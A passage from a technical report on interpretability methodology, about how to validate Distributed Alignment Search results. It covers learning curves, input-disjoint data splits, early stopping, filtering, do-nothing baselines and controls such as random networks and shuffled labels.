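The numbers in a progress bar can't replace this plot. Wu's tutorial displays accuracies of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94 at the end of each of its three epochs, but each comes from a single batch of 16 pairs, so the apparent improvement is only one more correct answer, 15 instead of 14. The displayed loss includes a penalty on the size of the subspace, so it can fall without any improvement in the fit. A fixed sample of training pairs, about as large as the validation set, gives a much better comparison.

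Measurements also have to be frequent enough to catch brief changes. Geiger and colleagues trained on batches of 6,400 pairs for at most ten epochs, or about 1,000 updates for hierarchical equality. Measuring once per epoch would give ten points and could miss a rise and fall within the first hundred updates, while measuring every 20 updates would give fifty points.

The curves should use the same kind of intervention as the final test. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose both the subspace and the word positions at which to intervene. The network could blend activations from several positions during training, but the final evaluation allowed only one-to-one swaps. When the penalty on spreading the intervention across positions was too strong, the method scored almost perfectly with blended activations and failed entirely with one-to-one swaps. A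 validation curve based on blended activations would have missed this failure. Curves for Boundless DAS should also use the final test's intervention, because the method swaps coordinates partially during training and fully or not at all during evaluation.

Two further plots require training new rotations. The first shows final held-out IIA against the number of training pairs, for example 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Each set should contain the smaller ones, and every run should have the same number of updates, because with equal epochs the smaller sets would also get less training. Plotting training IIA on the same axes helps reveal memorisation. A rotation that fits accidental patterns will often have high training IIA on 100 pairs and lower training IIA on 10,000, because fewer accidental solutions work for all of them. If a general subspace exists, held-out IIA should rise with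 the number of pairs until the two curves nearly meet. If training IIA falls and held-out IIA stays low, the high training IIA on small sets was probably memorisation.

The second curve shows final held-out IIA against k. It behaves differently from a model-size curve in ordinary machine learning because a larger k also means swapping more of the layer. IIA can fall when the extra coordinates carry information that should have come from the base input. In the sentence-inference experiment with two variables, training IIA at layer 11 was 91% at k = 64, 92% at k = 128 and 86% at k = 256. Overfitting cannot explain the fall, since these are training scores. The larger swap may have disturbed something else, or the optimiser may have found a worse solution.

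*Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies addition and subtraction in text and images, compares sizes k = 16, 22 and 32 after the same number of epochs, so differences in training time don't distort the comparison. For one variable at layer 9, training IIA was 100% at all three sizes. The smallest is preferable because it has about a third of the free parameters of the largest.

### When IIA rises on both training and unseen pairs

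Wu and colleagues plotted evaluation IIA for a sample of 100 Boundless DAS runs. In the runs that ended with a usable subspace, IIA rose quickly and remained stable as the subspace shrank, which is the result a researcher hopes for. The alignment evidently didn't need most of its initial coordinates.

If the curves for training and unseen pairs rise together, the rotation probably hasn't just memorised the training pairs, provided the unseen pairs include new inputs. The network itself could still be memorising, or the alignment could still be spurious. In the three-activation example, the diagonal direction would also work on unseen pairs if the second activation always differed in the useful direction.

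There is some evidence that learned swaps can have more influence than the network's own activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared DAS with copying the whole activation vector from the source. At the site where the network reads out its answer, copying everything gives the network's ordinary accuracy on the source inputs, with medians of 93–97% for the models tested. DAS had medians of 96–100% when trained with cross-entropy and 86–94% when trained with squared error. The swap can therefore correct mistakes the network would make by itself, and the result depends partly on the training objective. A high score on unseen pairs may overstate how much influence the subspace has in ordinary runs, though this doesn't make the subspace meaningless.

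### When IIA rises only on training pairs

The usual explanation for the gap is that the rotation has overfit its training pairs. If so, more distinct inputs or a smaller k should narrow it. Training IIA may fall as the gap closes, which would suggest that the original score depended on the rotation's extra freedom. Running DAS on shuffled labels, which a later section covers, gives a direct estimate of how much the rotation can memorise.

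Before accepting this explanation, the researcher should check the network's ordinary accuracy on the inputs in the unseen pairs, since even the right subspace may score badly where the network itself fails. The unseen pairs may also be harder, for example because the swap should change the answer in more of them, while in most training pairs the answer should stay the same. Comparing training and unseen IIA separately for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should not will show whether the mix of pairs explains the gap.

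### When IIA on unseen pairs rises and then falls

If training IIA keeps rising while validation IIA falls, the rotation probably learned something general first and then fit it to particular training pairs. The checkpoint with the best validation IIA may be worth keeping. But in a small validation set, a drop of two or three pairs could easily be noise, so the same pattern should appear with other seeds or a larger set before anyone interprets it.

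If training IIA falls at the same time, overfitting is a poor explanation. The learning rate may be too high, so the rotation overshoots a good solution. In Boundless DAS, the subspace may also have become too small. In Wu and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, its width shrank to zero, so the swap did nothing. Plotting the width next to the IIA makes this easy to see.

### When neither rises

A wrong hypothesis is one possible reason for a near-chance score, as with the identity of the first object in the hierarchical equality network. The same procedure found the two equality relations, so a general failure of the training code is unlikely to explain that score.

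The location may also be wrong. For the two equality relations, with d = 16 and k = 8, Geiger and colleagues report a training IIA of 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% in the third. Plausibly, the network had already combined the relations into an answer by then. A researcher who tested only the third layer could have rejected a hypothesis that fits the first layer perfectly.

Poor optimisation is harder to rule out. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a rival method that performed about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training budget. The method had at first appeared to match or beat published DAS results in almost every comparison, but those DAS runs had less data and fewer updates. Some of the low DAS scores therefore came from insufficient training and would have been weak evidence against the variables being tested.

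A quick check is to train on perhaps twenty pairs in a wide layer, where the rotation should have enough freedom to fit them. If training IIA stays low, the learning rate, the counterfactual labels or the swap code may be at fault. Another check is to set k = d, which should reproduce the source's answers if no information bypasses the layer. If both checks succeed and DAS still fails across several layers, sizes and seeds, the hypothesis becomes doubtful, although the variable could still be present in a form that no linear subspace captures.

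### When seeds disagree

The loss can have several local optima, which are rotations that no small adjustment would improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Both Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues therefore trained from three random seeds and reported the best result. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good alignment exists, but it doesn't show how often the method finds one.

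Training IIA helps explain why seeds disagree on unseen pairs. If the seeds with low unseen IIA also have low training IIA, they probably stopped at poor local optima, and longer training or a different starting rotation may help. If every seed fits the training pairs but only some succeed on unseen pairs, the training data do not determine the subspace well enough, and adding distinct inputs is likely to help more than training longer.

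Seeds with similar IIAs may still have found different subspaces. Comparing the rotation matrices entry by entry is misleading, since many matrices define the same subspace. The projection matrices P₁ and P₂ from the first section allow a better comparison:

overlap = trace(P₁P₂) / k

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and two random ones have an average overlap of k/d. With d = 16 and k = 8, that average is 0.5, so an overlap of 0.6 would be little evidence of agreement. Low overlap between two successful seeds could mean that the network stores the variable redundantly, that much of each subspace has no effect, or that at least one alignment is spurious, and the overlap alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

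### Early stopping

To stop early, the researcher measures validation IIA or loss at regular intervals and saves the rotation whenever the result improves. If it doesn't improve for a set number of steps, called the patience, training ends and the researcher runs the held-out test on the best saved rotation. The patience has to be shorter than the run to have any effect. Geiger and colleagues set it to 10,000 steps for hierarchical equality, but their runs lasted only about 1,000 steps, so early stopping could never have ended one.

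Using the test set to decide when to stop training inflates the test score, because the researcher picks the checkpoint partly for its luck on those pairs. Suppose 20 rotations would each get 80% right on an unlimited supply of new pairs. On a test set of 200 pairs, their scores would typically vary by about 3 percentage points around 80%. If the variations were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average, even though its true accuracy is 80%. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. It increases when the researcher also uses the same pairs to choose the best seed, layer and k.

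Benchmarks can have the same problem. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains features at several layers and word positions, takes the highest-scoring position at each layer, and reports the best layer. It also reports the average over layers, which depends less on one lucky result. Choosing the position and layer on validation pairs, then testing that choice once on held-out pairs, would remove the selection effect.

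When there are few pairs, the researcher can swap the training and test sets and train a second map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides its synthetic data into two parts, trains a map on each, tests it on the other and averages the two IIAs. It continues training for 400 epochs after the loss has converged and keeps the map with the best IIA. The test remains independent only if that choice uses no pairs from the test part. Some of the pairs in the training part can be set aside as a validation set for this purpose.

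Fixing the number of updates, k and the layer in advance is simpler and makes a validation set unnecessary. The resulting rotation may be slightly worse, but its held-out score needs no correction for selection. If someone has already used the test pairs to choose a checkpoint, those pairs have become validation pairs, and the final score has to come from new ones.

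## Which interventions should be held out when a task has few inputs?

Held-out IIA is informative only if the held-out pairs contain something the rotation could not have fitted during training. This is hard in a small task because its thousands of pairs all reuse the same few activation vectors.

### How a random split of pairs leaks

The obvious way to split the pairs is to shuffle them and set some aside. With N inputs, each input appears in 2N − 1 of the N² ordered pairs, including its pair with itself. For N = 100, that is 199 of 10,000 pairs. If the researcher trains on a random 8,000 pairs, the chance that a particular input appears in none of them is about 0.2¹⁹⁹, which is effectively zero. Training on far fewer pairs barely helps. With 500 training pairs, the chance is still only about 1 in 27,000, and with 100, about 86 of the 100 inputs appear in at least one training pair. Nearly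 every held-out pair therefore consists of two inputs that the rotation was already trained on.

The formula for the swap shows why this matters. It can be rearranged as

h_new = (h_b − P h_b) + P h_s

The swap keeps the part in brackets, which depends only on the base, and copies in the other part, which depends only on the source. A hundred inputs therefore give a hundred kept parts and a hundred copied parts, which combine to make all 10,000 interventions. In a random split, both parts of a held-out pair have usually appeared in training, and only their combination is new.

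A rotation can score well on held-out pairs without finding the variable if those pairs reuse the training inputs. Suppose the variable is either true or false and the experiment uses 100 inputs. In a layer with at least 99 activations, some direction will separate almost any 100 activation vectors into any two groups. A direction may therefore sort the inputs correctly just because there were so many directions to choose from. If it also influences the output, swaps along it can work on most pairs of those inputs, including the held-out pairs, and still fail on a new input.

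Biologists who predict which proteins interact ran into the same problem. *SPRINT*, a paper on human proteins, reports Park and Marcotte's finding that all methods did significantly better on test pairs whose proteins also appeared in training. Almost all the datasets then used for cross-validation consisted of such pairs, although these pairs made up only 19.2% of those in a large database. *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports a "huge bias" from a split that separated the pairs but not the proteins. Training only on pairs that contained no protein from the test group fixed this. The bias has the same source with rotations, but its size may not carry over because these studies trained classifiers.

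### Dividing the inputs before forming pairs

An input-disjoint split avoids the leak by dividing the inputs before forming pairs. If 80 of the 100 inputs are available for training and 20 are held out, the 10,000 pairs fall into four groups.

| Base | Source | Pairs | What a high IIA shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 6,400 | The rotation fits its training pairs |
| Seen | New | 1,600 | The subspace carries the right value on new inputs |
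| New | Seen | 1,600 | The swap replaces the old value in new inputs and leaves the rest usable |
| New | New | 400 | Both of these work together on new inputs |

Only the 400 pairs with two new inputs count towards held-out IIA in the strict sense. The 3,200 pairs with one new input are useful for diagnosis. If IIA is low with new sources and high with new bases, the subspace probably fails to pick up the variable from unfamiliar activations. The opposite pattern suggests the swap leaves some of the old value behind in a new base, or damages other information the later layers need.

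Of the 400 pairs, 20 combine an input with itself. The swap changes nothing in these self-pairs, so the researcher should drop them and keep the other 380. Self-pairs make up 5% of this group but only 1% of all pairs, so keeping them would slightly distort a comparison between the two. The 380 pairs come from just 20 inputs, so they provide less information than 380 unrelated tests would.

To measure the leak directly, the researcher can also hold back a fifth of the 6,400 pairs, which leaves 5,120 for training and 1,280 new pairs of inputs that appear in training. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* builds its test sets this way. The difference in IIA between those 1,280 pairs and the pairs with two new inputs shows how much a random split would have inflated the rotation's IIA.

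Tasks with continuous inputs mostly avoid this problem. For hierarchical equality, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* samples 1,280,000 interventions for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The objects are random vectors, so the same input is very unlikely to occur twice.

A disjoint split discards a larger share of the combinations when one intervention uses several sources. Swapping two variables, each from its own source, takes three inputs. A hundred inputs then give a million combinations. If 80 inputs are used for training and 20 are held out, 512,000 combinations contain only training inputs, 8,000 contain only held-out inputs and 480,000 are mixed. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, consider disjoint splits too restrictive for combinations of three or more because so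 little usable data remains. This objection is weaker in interpretability, where small tasks lack distinct inputs rather than labelled combinations. A biologist has to find out by experiment whether a drug binds a protein, but the high-level causal model can be used to compute the counterfactual label for any combination.

Ahmadian and colleagues' remedy, balancing the labels for each item, can still help with pairs that share inputs. They found that a trivial baseline, which looked only at how often each item had a positive label, could match leading models on ordinary test sets but fell close to chance when each item had about as many positive labels as negative ones. A similar shortcut is possible in an interchange experiment if one source nearly always appears with the label "true". In hierarchical equality, the researcher can prevent it by pairing every source with equal numbers of bases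 whose right-hand objects match and bases whose right-hand objects differ. A swap that always pushes a source's pairs towards "true" will then be right only half the time. Balancing removes only this shortcut, so it works best as an addition to the input-disjoint split.

### Which claim each split supports

A held-out intervention can be new even if its inputs are not. The table uses the sum x + y + z modulo 5, where each number runs from 0 to 4 and the variable is S = x + y. The 125 possible inputs form 15,625 ordered pairs.

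| New in the test | Example | Claim that a high IIA supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | A random fifth of the 15,625 pairs | The rotation works for new combinations of familiar inputs |
| Inputs | All pairs among 25 sums kept out of training | It works on activations that did not shape it |
| Combinations of values | Swaps that put S = 2 together with z = 3 | The variable has its effect whatever the other values are |
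| Symbols or entities | Sums with x = 4 or y = 4 | The subspace isn't tied to particular symbols |
| Sentence templates | Training on "3 plus 1 plus 2" and testing on "add 3, 1 and 2" | It isn't tied to one wording |
| Input lengths | Training on sums of three numbers and testing on sums of five, with S still the total of the first two | The variable has the same role in longer computations |

Testing on new pairs supports the weakest claim, and testing on new inputs supports a stronger one. The other splits test different kinds of generalization, so they can't be strictly ranked. A rotation may transfer to new wording but fail on longer sums, or the reverse. The researcher should decide which claim the experiment needs to support before choosing a split.

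If the order of x and y doesn't matter to the network's computation, 3 + 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 + 2 may produce nearly the same activations. A split by inputs should therefore keep them on the same side, as the split used to train the network did.

Holding out the combination S = 2 and z = 3 requires removing the five sums in which it occurs naturally, as well as every training pair in which a swap produces it by copying S = 2 from one input into another that has z = 3. Once the five sums are removed, 20 sources with S = 2 and 20 bases with z = 3 remain, which gives 400 test pairs. The inputs in these pairs all appear in training, but the test is harder than a random split because the rotation was never trained to produce this combination.

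Holding out a value of the variable is riskier than holding out a symbol, because a failure may reflect the geometry of the variable rather than a wrong hypothesis. Removing every input with x = 4 or y = 4 leaves 80 inputs, which still include all five values of S (for example, 1 + 3 = 4). A rotation that has found S should pass this test, provided the network itself handles the symbol correctly. Removing every input with S = 4 leaves only four values for training. If the layer has a separate direction for each value, training gives no signal for including the direction for 4, and the rotation will fail even though the network uses S. If the values lie on a circle, the other four determine its plane, and the missing value should work without further training.

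In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, holding out sentences was not enough to distinguish a trained network from a random one when the alignment map was flexible and nonlinear. The language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The variable is whether the giver is the person named first. In the main experiment, the training and test sets had different sentences but could share names. With the nonlinear map in place of a rotation, even a network with random weights reached nearly perfect IIA. When the two sets had no names in common, this alignment disappeared for the random network. In the trained network, the nonlinear map still reached perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well.

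When inputs are split by template or by length, the activations to be swapped may sit at a different position in each sentence, so the researcher needs a rule that fixes the position in advance, such as "the last token of the second number". Picking the best position for each new template would reintroduce selection on the test set. Among large benchmarks, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) holds out entities in one setting and templates in another, and *MIB* has a private test set with unseen names and objects.

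### Inputs new to the network and inputs new to the rotation

The network can have memorised an input that is new to the rotation. Separating such inputs from those that are new to both requires dividing the network's training inputs and its held-out inputs each into training and test sets for the rotation. For example, suppose the network trains on 60 of the 100 inputs, and the rotation trains on 40 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. This divides the inputs into four cells, and the table counts only pairs whose base and source belong to the same cell.

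| | Rotation trained on these inputs | Rotation did not train on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Network trained on them** | 40 inputs, 1,600 pairs. A high IIA shows a good fit, but the network may have memorised its answers and the rotation may have overfitted. | 20 inputs, 400 pairs. A high IIA shows that the rotation generalises, but the network may still have memorised these answers. |
| **Network did not train on them** | 20 inputs, 400 pairs. The network can't be recalling these answers, but the rotation may have overfitted. | 20 inputs, 400 pairs. Neither memorised answers nor fitted pairs can explain a high IIA, though a spurious alignment still could. |

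Comparing the cells is more informative than looking at any one of them. If IIA is high in the left column and low in the right, the rotation has probably overfitted. If it is high in the top row and low in the bottom, the next thing to check is the network's ordinary accuracy on the inputs it didn't train on. Low accuracy there points to memorisation. High accuracy suggests that the network handles new inputs differently from familiar ones. For instance, it may use stored answers for familiar inputs and compute the sum for new ones.

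If the rotation is trained only on the network's own training inputs, the bottom-left cell is empty, and a low score in the bottom-right cell could be due to the inputs being new to the network or new to the rotation. The top-right cell helps to separate these explanations. If IIA is high there, the rotation works on inputs it wasn't trained on, and the low score is probably due to the inputs being new to the network.

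### Dividing a small set of inputs three ways

Validation inputs must also come from the same hundred. Splitting them into 60 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing gives 3,600, 400 and 400 pairs, and the other 5,600 pairs mix inputs from different sets. The researcher makes every choice, including k, the layer and the seed, on the validation pairs and uses the test pairs once, after those choices are final.

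The validation inputs should be new in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a researcher keeps the test inputs separate but takes the validation pairs from the 60 training inputs. Validation IIA will then rise as the rotation overfits those inputs, and early stopping will never trigger. Comparing sizes will favour a large k for the same reason. The test score would still be valid, but the rotation would be badly chosen. The same rule applies to held-out numbers, so if the test holds out the number 4, the validation set should hold out another number, such as 3.

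*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* keeps development and test data separate in a small experiment that copies whole activations between addition problems. It compares layers and lengths of text on a development set, then runs its main configuration on 64 separate pairs, where the swap never produces the predicted answer. The comparison on the development set can't have affected that score. Huang and colleagues instead report the highest test score across all layers, so their test set also helps to choose the layer. *MIB* is stricter and has two test sets. Users can run the public one as often as they like while developing a method, which in practice makes it a second validation set, but the private one stays hidden from them. A researcher working alone can get some of this protection by saving the list of test inputs before training and running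 the final test with a script written in advance.

If 20 test inputs are too few, the researcher can divide the 100 inputs into five groups of 20 and train five rotations, each without one of the groups. Every input is then tested, and the five rounds give 2,000 pairs in which both inputs were held out, or 1,900 without the self-pairs. The five rotations may define five different subspaces, so the average score measures how well the training procedure works on this network. Each round also needs its own validation inputs, taken from the 80 outside its test group.

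### Tasks small enough to enumerate

With 125 inputs, a researcher can run all 15,625 interventions. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs and about 163 million ordered pairs, which may still be feasible to run on a one-layer network. But running every pair isn't always possible, even when every input can be listed. *MIB* includes every combination of one- and two-digit numbers in its arithmetic task, and its roughly 75,000 prompts would give more than five billion ordered pairs.

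Exhaustive evaluation removes sampling error, so it gives the exact IIA of one rotation on the whole task and finds every failure. A perfect score is held-out evidence only if the evaluated pairs didn't influence the rotation. In the conjunction network from the beginning of the report, the rotation followed from the weights and none of the sixteen pairs influenced it, so all sixteen count as tests. If DAS had trained on those pairs, the 100% would be a training score and there would be no held-out evidence.

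Holding out interventions is useful even when a task has so few inputs that the researcher could train on every possible pair. If the rotation gives the right answer on all of them, the algorithm does predict the result of every intervention on that subspace. But researchers usually want to conclude that the network uses the variable, and a rotation with enough freedom could produce the same agreement even if the network doesn't use it. If a rotation trained on some of the pairs also gives the right answer on the rest, that is evidence against this explanation.

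*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained a nonlinear map to find the identity of the first object in the hierarchical equality network. The map's IIA never exceeded 55%, barely above chance, when it was trained on 1,280,000 interventions, but it exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000. A task with 32 inputs has only 1,024 ordered pairs, so a map trained and scored on all of them could score almost perfectly for a variable that fails on a larger task. A rotation is less flexible and would fit less, by an amount that depends on the width of the layer.

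Exhaustive evaluation can't show that an explanation is unique, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched every subset of neurons for the intermediate variables of two candidate algorithms and found perfect alignments for both, each at several locations. Further testing on the same task could not have decided between them by IIA, because every score was already 100%.

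The most informative procedure is to train on some of the inputs, test every pair, and report accuracy separately for pairs with zero, one and two new inputs, because a single average is misleading. Suppose a rotation trained on 80 of 100 inputs scores 100% on pairs with no new inputs, 70% on pairs with one and 50% on pairs with two. Its average over all 10,000 pairs is 88.4%, even though it may do no better than guessing on new inputs.

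Some tasks are too small to test on held-out inputs. Conjunction has four inputs, and if one is held out, the only pair in which both inputs are new is that input paired with itself, where the swap does nothing. In such cases, the researcher can work out the alignment from the weights or enlarge the task until there are enough inputs to hold some out. For instance, changing the modulus from 5 to 7 in the three-number sum raises the number of inputs from 125 to 343.

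### Filtering to inputs the network answers correctly

Researchers often discard inputs that the network gets wrong before they test an alignment. Huang and colleagues mostly do so to explain why the model succeeds, and because interpretability methods might be biased in different ways on its mistakes. *MIB* drops an example if the model errs on the base or any of the sources. Both choices are reasonable, since the network's own mistakes would also lower IIA.

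However, filtering narrows the claim, sometimes severely. Gemma-2 2B, one of the language models in the benchmark, answers 65% of the addition prompts correctly. If errors on the base and the source are independent, only about 42% of pairs remain. A high IIA on those pairs would describe how the model adds only when it gets both sums right.

The remaining inputs may also be biased in favour of the hypothesis. For example, a network that should compute x + y + z modulo 5 might ignore z and always output S = x + y. It would be right only when z = 0, on 25 of the 125 inputs. After filtering, every base has z = 0, so copying S from any source gives the output that the full algorithm predicts. IIA is 100% on the 625 remaining pairs but 20% on all 15,625, so the filtered score would support an algorithm that the network doesn't use. An accuracy of 20% would make the problem obvious, but a network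 with a partial shortcut and an accuracy of 80% could mislead in the same way and be harder to notice.

The filter also causes a problem when a network has memorised its training inputs. Suppose it has memorised all 60 of them and guesses among five answers on the other 40 inputs. About eight of those 40 will pass the filter by luck. More than three-quarters of the remaining pairs (3,600 of about 4,600) will then consist only of memorised inputs, and the bottom row of the two-by-two table will be almost empty. It is safer to measure accuracy separately on training inputs and unseen inputs, and to filter only if both accuracies are high.

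Filtering by the network's ordinary answers is legitimate if the rule is fixed in advance and applied equally to the training, validation and test sets. Filtering by whether the intervention succeeded would be circular. Even a proper filter doesn't remove every effect of the network's mistakes. Swapping S from (1, 2, 0) into (4, 4, 3) should produce the same answer as the ordinary input (1, 2, 3), but the network may get that input wrong even if it answers both the base and the source correctly. A perfect alignment would reproduce this mistake and be marked wrong. Reporting IIA with and without the filter, and the share of inputs that passed it, lets readers see how much the score depends on the selection.

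## How high must a held-out score be, and compared with what?

A held-out IIA of 90% may be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on what score a researcher could get without finding the variable. The simplest comparison is the do-nothing score, the IIA from leaving the base activations unchanged. If the network gets every ordinary input right, a researcher can calculate this score from the high-level causal model alone.

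### The do-nothing score

The Boolean conjunction network has few enough cases to list them all. V₁ is the first input, and the network's answer is true only if both inputs are 1. After an intervention on V₁, the counterfactual label is true if the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. The table gives this label for all sixteen pairs of base and source, in bold where it differs from the network's answer to the base without the intervention.

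| Base and its ordinary answer | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), false | false | false | false | false |
| (1, 0), false | false | false | false | false |
| (0, 1), false | false | false | **true** | **true** |
| (1, 1), true | **false** | **false** | true | true |

Making no swap gives the right answer on the twelve pairs that are not in bold, so it scores 12/16 (75%). The wrong alignment from the first section, which swaps the unrotated unit h₁, scores 15/16 overall but only 3/4 on the four pairs whose label should change. Making no swap scores 0/4 on those pairs.

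| Intervention | All 16 pairs | 4 changed pairs | 12 unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answer false | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Copy the whole layer from the source | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Swap one random direction (average) | 79% | 50% | 89% |
| Swap h₁ | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| Swap the correct direction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three interventions have the same overall score, although they do very different things. Copying the whole layer does as well as the wrong alignment on the changed pairs, but it also replaces V₂ and so gets three of the unchanged pairs wrong. The unchanged pairs are worth keeping because they reveal swaps that transfer too much, but they need a separate score.

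A small test set makes the problem worse. If a researcher picks four of the sixteen pairs at random, there is a 12/16, or 75%, chance of leaving out the one pair on which the wrong alignment fails. In about 27% of such test sets, no label should change, so doing nothing would score 100%.

The overall IIA also depends on how many changed pairs the test set contains. If c is their share, then

IIA = c × (IIA on changed pairs) + (1 − c) × (IIA on unchanged pairs)

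With c = 1/4, the wrong alignment gets 94%. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would get 87.5% with the same network and subspace. If two papers sample their pairs differently, readers can't compare their overall IIAs without correcting for that difference.

The do-nothing score depends on the task and the hypothesis. For the sum x + y + z modulo 5, with S = x + y as the variable, the source and base have the same S in a fifth of all pairs, so doing nothing scores 20%. Wu and colleagues found different baselines for rival hypotheses about the same network. In their price task, a language model decides whether an amount falls between two bounds. A random rotation scored about 50% for the hypothesis that the model checks each bound separately. It scored about 60% for two other hypotheses, one with the midpoint of the bounds as its variable and one with the pair of bounds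 as a single variable, because the interventions flipped the answer less often.

They compared each IIA with both a baseline and the model's ordinary accuracy of 85%. A simple way to combine the three numbers is

(IIA − baseline) / (ordinary accuracy − baseline)

The two less successful hypotheses peaked at an IIA of about 72%, which is 0.48 on this scale. The bound-checking hypotheses reached 1 or slightly more. Scores above 1 are possible because a swap can correct some of the network's mistakes.

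### Controls and what they exclude

A learned rotation has an advantage over no intervention because it was trained to produce the counterfactual labels. Controls show how much of the score this advantage could explain.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Swaps k random directions without training | Almost any swap of this size works |
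| Random network | Randomises every weight and trains a new rotation | The method doesn't need a learned computation |
| Layer-by-layer randomisation | Randomises the layers in turn, starting at the output | The score doesn't depend on what those layers learned |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the counterfactual labels among the pairs | The rotation can memorise labels |
| Control task | Gives each input an arbitrary value, or each value an arbitrary answer | The rotation can fit an arbitrary rule |
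| Plausible wrong variable | Trains a rotation for a rival algorithm | The experiment doesn't separate the two algorithms |

The random subspace is the easiest control to run and the weakest. In the conjunction network, about one random direction in nineteen gets all sixteen pairs right, because any direction within a few degrees of the correct one works. In larger networks, random directions rarely have much effect. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding a causally effective direction on 29 tasks, nearly all about English grammar. They measured the log odds-ratio, which is zero if the swap has no effect and rises as the swap shifts probability from the base's answer to the source's. In a language model with a billion parameters, DAS averaged 10.74 and a random direction averaged 0.03. This shows that training the direction matters, but not whether the training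 found something the model uses.

### Random networks and the effect of width

Training a new rotation on a network with random weights is a stricter control because the search has the same freedom as before. When Geiger and colleagues ran this control for hierarchical equality, IIA rose above chance only in very wide hidden layers. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post by Ming, reports that the highest of these scores was 0.64, for a layer 256 times as wide as the input.

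Geiger and colleagues took the test as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, which is fair for a layer of sixteen activations, where the trained network scored 100%. But a researcher who gets 65% in a layer of 4,096 activations has found almost nothing, even though that is well above 50%. The random network therefore needs the same width, k, training pairs and number of updates as the trained one. Scores on random networks can be far higher still if the alignment map is nonlinear.

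Ming's own experiments used BERT, a language model with 768 activations per position, on the sentence-inference task from the original DAS paper. The post is not peer reviewed and covers only one model and one task. Ming trained rotations at layer 9 with k = 256 for each of two variables. The trained model's IIA was 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 across three seeds. With random weights, IIA was 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 at k = 64, 128 and 256. Even the lowest trained score is more than twice the highest random-weight score.

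Ming also randomised the trained model one part at a time, starting at the output. The F1 column gives the model's ordinary performance on the task.

| Randomised parts | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
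| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The table supports the post's conclusion that DAS depends on the learned weights. The fourth row is the most informative about whether later layers use the variable. In that model, layer 9 still contains everything it learned, but every later layer is random and has never learned to respond to it. DAS still reached 0.699, apparently by finding a direction that carries the right information and happens to influence the random layers. For the claim that later layers use the variable, the trained model's 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.699, not with the fully random model's 0.339.

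In the remaining rows, the IIA moved between 0.328 and 0.416 in no clear order as Ming randomised the layers below layer 7, so a difference of a few points between any two rows means little.

### Is 0.50 the right chance level?

Ming describes the random model's 0.36–0.39 as well below a chance level of 0.50. This should raise a question about the metric, though Ming treats it as reassuring. If the labels are balanced, a network that always gives the same answer is right on half the pairs. To score 0.36 on a large balanced test set, a network would have to consistently favor the wrong answer, and reversing every answer would then give 0.64.

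A possible explanation, suggested by the task column, is that the networks in the lower rows name the same class for every input. F1 for a class combines precision, the fraction of the network's answers naming that class that are right, with recall, the fraction of the class's examples that the network finds. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. If a network always names the same one of two balanced classes, F1 is 0.667 for that class and zero for the other, so macro-F1 is 0.333. The task score in the lower rows is also 0.333, and the IIAs of the most heavily randomised models are close to it.

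If the IIA column is also a macro-F1, a constant output would score 0.333, and the random model's scores are slightly above chance. This is a conjecture, since the post defines IIA as a proportion of hits. Unbalanced labels could also give a constant output a score near one-third. In both cases, 0.50 would be the wrong reference for a network with constant output. DAS would still do much better on the trained model, but the claim that it does worse than chance on a random one probably doesn't hold.

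A researcher can compare the held-out score with reference scores calculated on the same test pairs with the same metric. These can include the scores from making no intervention, from always giving one fixed answer (for each possible answer), and from copying the whole layer. It also helps to count how often the network gives each answer after the swap. If it gives the same answer for 98% of pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) mostly measures how common that answer is among the labels.

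### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the counterfactual labels keeps the network and the pairs the same but removes the rule that connects the pairs to their labels. Training IIA on the shuffled labels therefore estimates how much the rotation can memorise. If a rotation reaches 90% on the real training labels and 85% on shuffled ones, the 90% is very weak evidence. Held-out IIA on shuffled labels should stay at chance, and a higher value usually indicates a leak or a mistake in the code.

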